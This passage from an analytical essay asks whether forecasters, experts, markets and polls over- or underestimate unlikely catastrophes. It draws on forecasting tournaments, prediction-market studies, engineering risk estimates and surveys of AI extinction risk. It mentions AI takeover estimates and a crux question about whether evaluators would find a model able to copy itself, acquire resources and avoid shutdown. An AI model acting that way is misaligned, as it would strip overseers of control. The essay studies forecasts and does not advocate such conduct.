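Moore and colleagues followed only the most likely outcome, so they have no separate calibration curve for unlikely ones. But most of the questions had two possible answers, so a forecaster who gave 95% to one answer gave 5% to the other, and the high-confidence results give a rough idea of how unlikely outcomes fared. Forecasts made with 95% confidence were right 90% of the time. Forecasters were completely certain in 7.8% of cases, and were right in only 84% of those. So outcomes given 5% seem to have happened about 10% of the time, and outcomes given 0% about 16%. These figures are approximate because some questions had three or more answers, but they suggest that forecasters gave unlikely outcomes too little probability.

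This may not extend to catastrophes. IARPA tried to avoid events with a chance below 10% or above 90% because it thought they were too easy to forecast. A volunteer who put an outcome at 2% was therefore usually disagreeing with the people who had picked the question, and a set of events that really had a 2% chance would probably have produced fewer upsets. An unlikely outcome can also be undramatic, such as a government surviving when everybody expects it to fall.

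Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that superforecasters' forecasts became significantly less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 10%, which turns a 4% into a 0. That is a reason to take a superforecaster's distinction between 4% and 8% seriously, but the test provides little evidence about the distinction between 0.4% and 0.8%.

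### Events that can happen on any day

Questions about catastrophes nearly always ask whether something, such as a war, will happen before a deadline. Some other questions are about events with a known date, such as elections. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, compared the two kinds on Metaculus, a website where people earn reputation points for accurate forecasts. They sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand and found 775 with a fixed date and 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. They then examined 202 forecasters who had answered many questions of both kinds.

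When these forecasters gave events a 25% chance, fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and open-ended events 17.1% of the time. The gap was larger for more likely events. Open-ended events that happened 70% of the time had an average forecast of 79%.

Hoga and Lehmann blame the timing of the reward. Metaculus hands out points as soon as it knows the answer. If the event happens, forecasters who said it would get their points early, but if it doesn't, everyone has to wait for the deadline. Impatient forecasters therefore care more about their score in the case where the event happens, and should raise their forecast to improve it. In the simplest version of the model, the best forecast to submit is

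*G* = (*p* + *qr*) ÷ (1 + *qr*)

where *p* is the probability the forecaster really believes, *q* is the probability that the event happens early and *r* is how much more early points are worth. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a war has a 10% chance of starting this year and a 10% chance of starting next year, and values this year's points 20% more than next year's. The forecaster believes 20% but does best by submitting 21.6%.

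That is a small distortion, and the one on Metaculus was much larger. To submit 25% while believing 17.1%, a forecaster would have to value early points about 60% more than points at the deadline, even if every event that happened did so early. Half of the forecasts covered less than four months, and few people are that impatient over four months. Forecasters may care more about the attention they get for calling a dramatic event early than about the points. Or they may have believed that upheavals were more common than they are.

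Hoga and Lehmann doubt this second explanation because of questions that ask the reverse, which can resolve early only as "no." On a limited set of these, forecasts were too low, as their theory predicts, and they find a cognitive bias that changes direction with the wording implausible. But an exaggerated belief in upheaval would produce this pattern, since someone who overestimates the chance that a president leaves office before June will underestimate the chance that the president stays in office until June.

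If the cause is impatience for points, forecasters' private beliefs are better calibrated than the forecasts they report, and an unscored survey wouldn't have the problem. If the cause is a belief in upheaval, a survey would have the problem too, and salience might be part of the reason.

The open-ended questions were more often about geopolitics, health, technology and Russia, while a quarter of the fixed-date forecasts were about elections. Hoga and Lehmann reweighted the forecasts to balance 80 topics, and the gap hardly changed. So the topic of a question doesn't explain the gap, though a label such as "geopolitics" covers both invasions and trade agreements.

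The gap between fixed-date and open-ended events is less certain at low probabilities, where forecasts of catastrophes usually fall. For forecasts of 10%, the study's simplest statistical model, which pools everybody's forecasts, implies that about 5% of fixed-date events and 2% of open-ended ones happened. The model that compares each forecaster's answers on the two kinds of question and balances the topics implies 5% to 6% for both. Both models therefore imply that events given a 10% chance happened about half as often as forecast, or less. These figures are rough because both models fit straight lines, which work badly near the ends of the scale. At a forecast of 1%, the lines give a frequency below zero.

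Low-probability forecasts seem to have been too high on Metaculus and too low in the Good Judgment Project. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, since IARPA screened out questions about unlikely events.

### Cheap bets on prediction markets

A price of 5 cents for a prediction-market contract that pays $1 suggests a probability of about 5%. Bets on unlikely winners, or longshots, lose more money on average than bets on favorites, especially at racetracks. This is the *favorite–longshot bias*. If it holds on prediction markets, prices may make catastrophes look more likely than they are.

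*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a licensed American market, and found that low-priced ones won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees. According to Whelan's summary of the study, buyers of contracts priced under 10 cents made very large losses on average.

The evidence from Polymarket, a larger market, is more complicated. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades. They calculated the return on contracts under 10 cents by counting every contract equally, by pooling all the money, and by grouping related contracts into events (all the candidates in one election, for example) and counting every event equally. The last column gives the difference between how often the contracts paid out and how often their prices implied they would.

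| Method | Average return | Payout frequency minus price |
|---|---|---|
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.24 points |
| All purchases pooled | −19.3% | −0.23 points |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +0.20 points |

Buyers lost money under two of the methods and gained under the third. The pooled loss is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain.

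In the first row, contracts paid out slightly more often than their prices implied, yet buyers lost money. This can happen because the return depends on the size of the error relative to the price. Suppose a 1-cent contract pays out 0.5% of the time and a 9-cent contract pays out 9.5% of the time. The two errors are half a percentage point in opposite directions, so they cancel out, but buyers of the first contract lose 50% of their money and buyers of the second gain about 6%, for an average loss of 22%. Small errors in probability can therefore produce big losses on longshots. In the pooled data, the average contract under 10 cents cost about 1.2 cents and paid out just under 1% of the time.

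Results also varied by subject. Longshots in politics lost money by both main methods, 16% with contracts counted equally and 46% with the money pooled. Longshots in sports gained money, while those in weather lost 25% by one method and gained 25% by the other.

Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on the highest temperature of the day in ten cities. Two days ahead, unlikely temperatures were about 0.9 points too expensive. Six hours before the daily peak, the larger error was in the favorites, which were about 10 points too expensive. The study is small and covers one kind of contract, but it is a useful check on explanations based on vividness, because traders overpaid for unlikely temperatures even though a high of 24 degrees in Toronto is hardly more vivid than one of 22.

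A high price doesn't prove that traders overestimate the probability. People buy lottery tickets knowing that the odds are terrible, and some traders may likewise give extra weight to a small chance of a large win. Their purchases would raise the price even if they knew the true odds. Traders also have to leave their money in the market until a question resolves. Someone who bets against a 3-cent contract puts up 97 cents to earn 3, a poor return if the answer is a year away, so traders may not bother to correct the price. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested a related idea by looking at events where betting against several outcomes ties up less cash. Longshot losses were no smaller there, which counts against a simple explanation based on the cost of tying up money.

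### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock's long-range study covers much longer periods. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same and also judged whether particular borders would change or regions would secede. The last of these forecasts resolved in 2022.

The forecasters, who were specialists and educated generalists, gave probabilities on an 11-point scale in steps of 10%. Some complained that it was too coarse for unlikely events, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if the probability seemed closer to 0 than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero.

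Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions came true and the average forecast was 6 points too high. Of the border questions, 23% came true and the average forecast was 3 points too low. This is weak evidence that dread of nuclear weapons raised the forecasts, because only five of the 42 nuclear questions came true, and those five came from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Two or three more positive results would have removed the overestimate, and Tetlock and colleagues thought that Iran could plausibly have supplied one. Over 10 years, the nuclear forecasts were about right on average.

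Specialists in nuclear proliferation also did better than the generalists. They overestimated by 4 points over 25 years, compared with 6 for the generalists. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers, compared with the generalists' 52%, and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 13%. Specialists on borders had no such advantage.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The last two columns of the table show the constant yearly risk that would produce the average answers.

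| Period | Other forecasters | Proliferation specialists | Yearly risk, others | Yearly risk, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 25 years | 18% | 11% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 50 years | 30% | 29% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 42% | 40% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The specialists' answers fit a fairly steady risk of about 0.5% a year. The others saw a much higher risk in the near future, but agreed with the specialists about the whole century. The scale could explain part of this difference, because a 10-year risk of 5% had to be rounded to either 0 or 10%.

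Nobody used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists scored better. But the specialists on average gave this outcome an 89% probability and the others gave it 82%, so the evidence favors the specialists by a factor of only about 1.09. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average log penalty of 3.21 against 2.63 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this must happen whenever an elite is more dismissive of a risk than everyone else and the disaster occurs.

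Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile counted more near-misses in the Cold War and gave higher probabilities of a future nuclear war. Perhaps the near-misses came to mind easily and inflated their estimates. Or they may have known the history better, and near-misses are evidence about how often war nearly breaks out. We can't tell which explanation is right from the quarter century without nuclear war after 1997.

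### The 2022 tournament three years later

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity, many of them as far ahead as 2100. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress.

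According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

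However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favors both rules. Always predicting no disaster earns an almost perfect score until a disaster happens. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

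The worst errors were about AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
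| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Most of these four misses happened because language models improved much faster than people expected, so they are closer to one or two independent misses. Forecasters overestimated progress in at least two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

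In 2022 these forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is evidence against the idea that they were overexcited about what it would be able to do. This doesn't directly test their estimates of catastrophe, because a person can be wrong about how fast AI improves and right about how dangerous it is. But anyone who gave a low probability of catastrophe partly because they expected slow progress had a reason to reconsider.

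The institute also compared forecasters' scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about long-run risks. The test is weak, since 38 questions don't separate forecasters very well and the unlikely events among them barely affect the scores. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of forecasting artificial general intelligence.

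### The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

Engineers estimated the risk of technical disasters long before forecasting tournaments existed, and in two well-known cases there are now enough flights or years of operation to check those estimates.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could expect to lose one Shuttle in about 270 years of daily launches. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about one per 68 flights.

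Since the engineers may have had *Challenger* in mind when they answered, the fairest test is the 110 flights after it. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 implied that NASA would lose about one Shuttle on those flights, and it lost one. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 implied about a 0.1% chance of losing any, and was too low by a factor of around a thousand. The managers underestimated a vivid kind of disaster, but they had reasons to want the number to be small.

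The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which at that rate would mean about one core melt. At least five large reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

How badly the estimate failed depends on how one counts the meltdowns. If the true rate was one per 20,000 reactor-years and the five meltdowns were independent, the chance of at least five is 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting those as one accident leaves three accidents, and the chance of at least three is 8%. Chernobyl's design was also very different from the American designs the study examined. Excluding it leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two is 26%. The study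 probably underestimated the risk, but the record doesn't rule out that it was about right.

People remember these two cases partly because the disasters happened. If engineers had overestimated the risk of a machine that then ran safely for forty years, there would have been no inquiry and probably no famous report. So the two cases can't show that experts usually underestimate the risk of technical disasters, but they are counterexamples to the idea that experts always inflate the risk of anything spectacular.

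### Vivid and mundane questions with the same base rate

To measure secondary bias in forecasts, researchers would have to compare vivid questions with mundane ones about equally likely events. None of the datasets above contains this comparison, and nobody appears to have published one. Moore and colleagues grouped questions by how confident people were, Hoga and Lehmann by how events resolve, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe by price and subject. Politics may well be more vivid than the weather, but it also attracts different traders, more money and longer-running contracts, so comparing the two subjects would not isolate the effect of vividness.

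Researchers could build such a dataset from existing records. People who hadn't seen the forecasts or the outcomes would rate how vivid each Metaculus question was. Researchers would then match vivid and mundane questions on topic, length and type of deadline, and compare how often events with the same forecast happened.

Finding enough questions would be difficult. Suppose forecasters give 5% to both mundane and vivid events, but the mundane ones happen 5% of the time and the vivid ones 2.5%, so that vividness doubles the forecast. Having the usual 80% chance of detecting this effect at the 5% significance level would take about 900 questions in each group. Hoga and Lehmann's collection had 2,005 questions across all probability levels. If the forecasts were 1% and the vivid events happened 0.5% of the time, it would take about 4,700 questions in each group.

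## Tournament estimates of AI catastrophe

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but the tournament was mainly about larger dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics were to devastate humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so participants gave their answers before most of the public had used a chatbot.

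The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some of the institute's posts reverse the two numbers. The experts specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the institute mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts.

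The institute paid participants for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which paid them for predicting the forecasts of both groups. It also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

The table shows the median answers for 2100. Extinction here includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
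|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of AI extinction started at 6% and halved during the tournament, while the superforecasters' started at 0.5%. But few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the fall in the experts' median may partly reflect who was still answering. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format for the lack of persuasion. They had argued in slow written threads with about a dozen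 mostly anonymous teammates, and one had often waited more than a week for a reply.

Forecasters also disagreed widely within each group, which the medians don't show. The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most AI experts' answers fell between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

### AI and nuclear war

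Nuclear war is at least as easy to picture as an AI takeover, and far more films and photographs show what it would look like. If studying a vivid danger inflated experts' estimates, nuclear experts should have been as far above the superforecasters as AI experts were. But for catastrophe, the AI experts' median was almost six times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' was twice the superforecasters'. So something besides daily contact with a frightening subject seems to be behind the AI experts' estimates.

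The historical record may explain why the two groups disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war. Both groups knew that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which gave them a starting point for estimating the risk of nuclear war. AI has no comparable record, so forecasters could choose very different reference classes and reach very different estimates.

The comparison looks different for extinction. Experts' estimates were higher than superforecasters' by 2.6 percentage points for AI and 0.5 for nuclear war, but the ratios between the two groups' estimates were almost the same, at 7.9 and 7.4. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. These ratios are rough, partly because only about 14 nuclear experts took part, but they suggest that experts gave much higher estimates than superforecasters for extinction in general, rather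 than for AI in particular.

Superforecasters gave AI catastrophe low probabilities but still made it a priority. The institute asked everyone to divide an extra $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in the survey after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing spending on any of these risks. They may have thought AI was more neglected than nuclear weapons, or they might have given extinction a high decision weight. Their answers are not enough to tell which.

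### Pessimists, joiners and good guessers

Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks too. This correlation counts against a salience effect specific to AI, since a fear of killer robots wouldn't make anyone more pessimistic about pandemics. It suggests general pessimism, perhaps a belief that civilization is fragile and governments respond badly. The correlation could also come from how people use small numbers. Someone who writes 1% to mean "almost certainly not" will write it for every unlikely disaster on the list, while someone else writes 0.001%. That would be close to primary bias, not salience. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, concedes that nobody knows how to elicit such low probabilities properly. He said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*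 (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its members consider extinction from AI one of the world's most important problems. The difference in attendance is a clear sign of selection, since people who worry about AI catastrophe are more likely to study it, join such a movement and spend months in a tournament on existential risk.

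But selection doesn't show whether their estimates are wrong. Some may have joined the movement because the arguments convinced them. Others may have adopted their friends' estimates, or may think of AI catastrophe easily because people around them talk about it, which would make it salient without vivid imagery. The experts weren't simply repeating the movement's best-known estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of its founders, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1%. The nuclear experts put the chance of extinction at 0.55%, although extinction is the narrower outcome.

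Skilled forecasters can also give high estimates. In 2022, Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Some of its members had ties to effective altruism, so we can't tell from this example whether the estimate reflects the team's skill or who joined it.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks. The top fifth of experts on this measure put AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for experts overall, and the top fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. However, this measure can favor people with low estimates even if they aren't better judges. Suppose two participants both assume that everyone else thinks roughly as they do. One puts AI extinction at 0.2% and guesses 0.2% for both groups, while the other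 puts it at 25% and guesses 25%. The true medians are 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, so the first participant scores far better without knowing any more about AI or other people. Some of this seems to have happened. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range estimates.

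Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Many superforecasters know each other and have discussed forecasts together for years, so their scores may partly reflect that familiarity. I think selection and familiarity explain this result better than salience does.

### Short deadlines and long ones

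Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Their explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. This tendency could explain why neither side changed its views much after four months of discussion.

A more charitable explanation is that people who expect the danger to come from systems far more capable than those of 2022 have no reason to make unusual forecasts about benchmarks or spending in 2024. On that view, disagreement should appear only at long range. The pattern therefore fits either motivated reasoning or a real difference of argument. It doesn't fit simple salience very well, because a danger that comes to mind easily should raise estimates for every deadline, yet the experts put AI extinction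 by 2030 at only 1 in 5,000.

| AI extinction by | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.1 | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8 |

In percentage points, the groups nearly agreed about 2030 and diverged for later dates, while the ratio between their estimates was largest for 2030 and then shrank (last two columns). The 2030 ratio may not mean much, since few people can distinguish 1 in 5,000 from 1 in a million. But the groups did differ on timing, with superforecasters placing roughly 92% of their estimated risk after 2050, compared with 63% for the experts.

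Much of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts comes from when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any job a person can. Among participants who answered a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters had put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.225% in the tournament, and the AI experts had put it at 2%. When the survey asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters went up to 1% and the experts to 6%. On the same assumption, their estimates for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The experts' estimate for 2200 was therefore little more than twice the superforecasters', compared with about nine times for 2100 in the tournament.

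According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. A superforecaster who now expects AGI much sooner should give a higher probability of extinction than in 2022. But based on the superforecasters' own answers, that change alone would raise their estimate of extinction by 2100 to about 1%, not to the experts' figure.

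In their written arguments, forecasters who gave low estimates said that AGI was far off, that enthusiasts had wrongly predicted it before, and that killing almost everyone would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 people are thought to belong to uncontacted tribes, twice the number needed to count as survival. Forecasters who gave high estimates cited the speed of recent progress and the possibility that an AI could design a pathogen.

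One team suggested that non-Western militaries might adopt AI more recklessly because they hadn't taken films like *The Terminator* to heart. On that view, such films make a catastrophe less likely. Films may also have influenced forecasters in ways their written arguments don't show, since people's stated reasons aren't always their real ones.

### Eight weeks of argument

Participants may have failed to agree because they had too many questions and too little time for each. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and one question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that left the human population tiny or very poor for at least a million years. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a "concerned" group of 11 domain experts, recommended by staff at the funder Open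 Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism community, and a "skeptic" group of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The institute chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how opinion divides among experts generally.

The groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, partly on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics' estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

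The participants also looked for *cruxes*, near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that skeptics gave this about a 1% chance and said they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. A typical skeptic therefore expected the question to add only about 0.009 percentage points (1% × 0.9) to their estimate. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

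This makes it hard to explain the gap by ignorance of the arguments or by different expectations for the next few years. The groups nearly agreed about the long run. Both put the chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 at about 90%. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable within the next thousand years. They differed most about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

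The skeptics took as their reference class a world that usually changes slowly, while the concerned group took what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Salience could explain either choice, since people are likely to use the history that comes to mind first. But both are also ordinary arguments that don't rely on a vivid story about robots.

The concerned group's summary of its own position began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. On that view, survival is the outcome that depends on many steps, so forecasters who expect it have to multiply the probabilities of those steps. The group's greater weight on theoretical arguments with several steps might look like the conjunction fallacy, but it is not necessarily one.

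The skeptics wanted to see harm before they would raise their estimates much. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Conditional Trees*, for which they interviewed experts and asked eight skeptical superforecasters to rate possible warning signs. The superforecasters thought questions about concrete harm from AI would be the most informative, while the experts also cared about advanced capabilities and whether researchers had aligned AI with human intentions. Waiting for harm is a sensible rule for most forecasts, but for a danger that has never happened, it exposes a forecaster to the error that Yudkowsky and Wiener worry about, in which the lack of examples keeps the estimate low.

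Some of the skeptics disliked the label. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the full report on the project, quotes one who said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die the same way they would to a 25% chance. A policymaker who asked both sides only how urgent the problem was might not have noticed that their probability estimates differed by a factor of 200.

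### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest estimates come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers given from May 19 to June 10, 2026, using the same definition of catastrophe as in 2022. The experts gave one set of answers assuming AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming it matches or surpasses the best humans at both thinking and physical tasks by then.

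| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who wasn't sure which world to expect should give an estimate for 2100 between 2% and 10%. That is below the 2022 estimate of 12%, even though AI had since improved much faster than forecasters expected. The most likely reason is that the panel draws on a wider range of experts than the tournament did. Experts may also have become less worried over those four years. Because the two groups contain different people, we can't tell from the medians how much each reason contributed.

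The panel also forecast a smaller disaster, an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters thought a large accident more likely than the experts did, although the superforecasters of 2022 had thought the death of a tenth of humanity much less likely than the experts did. This suggests that superforecasters don't give low probabilities to every alarming AI outcome. The public's estimate was the lowest, which doesn't fit the view that ordinary people exaggerate AI disasters. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors in infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which is much like the AI disasters in films.

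It isn't always obvious what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some experts thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated nuclear war and pandemics as separate dangers. Two people who agree on how likely a designed pandemic is could therefore give different estimates for AI, depending on whether they blame the software or the person who used it.

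### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives." His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

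This was close to a natural experiment on salience, at least for specialists, who already knew that prominent researchers gave such estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, had long put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10% to 20%. If specialists' estimates jumped in September, the extra attention would be an obvious possible explanation, although a resignation is also some evidence about how a company behaves. This is a much weaker test of salience for the public. Millions of people learned for the first time that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone, and it is reasonable to raise an estimate after hearing that from experts.

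The rise from 53% to 73% in recent polls of Americans' fears about AI might reflect little more than wording, because the questions were different. In October 2025, 53% told Yahoo and YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Common Dreams' headline in mid-September 2026 was *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance could truthfully say that it is unlikely, that AI could end humanity and that they are concerned about it.

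Repeated questions provide better evidence. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. The share concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 45% and 44%. Vivid headlines alone wouldn't produce that pattern unless conservatives had missed them, so political loyalties probably matter more here. Because the surveys were three years apart, the comparison can't isolate any change in September. But YouGov reported that worry was increasing that month in both the United States (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026) and Britain (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*).

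None of these figures is a probability. If 53% of people call extinction likely, that doesn't mean people give it a 53% chance. The September polls all came within about three weeks of Coxon's post, so they can't show whether the worry lasted. The earthquake insurance figures suggest it might fade.

Markets and crowd forecasts, the natural places to look for a change in probabilities, both have problems with this subject. A trader who bets correctly on extinction can't collect, so the price of such a contract is a poor guide to its probability. On a crowd platform, a rise after the news could come from worried newcomers joining, even if none of the earlier forecasters changed their minds.

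The expert panel avoids that problem because the institute can put the same question to the same people, as it has already done for AI's general importance. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the technology of the century has grown from 38% to 53% since the panel's first survey. The answers on catastrophe from May and June 2026 are a good baseline for September. If the same experts later raised their estimates of AI catastrophe but not of the smaller AI disaster, salience would be a plausible cause. If they raised both, they might just have seen AI improve.

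Attention could also have pushed estimates down. In the 2023 project, six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, which they thought made precautions more likely. The panic in September 2026 could have made a forecaster who reasoned this way slightly more hopeful.

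## How the wording of a question changes a small probability

The Forecasting Research Institute also put the 2022 tournament's extinction questions to the public, recruiting 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The graduates' median estimates were a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered what the institute had gained by asking the superforecasters and experts at all.

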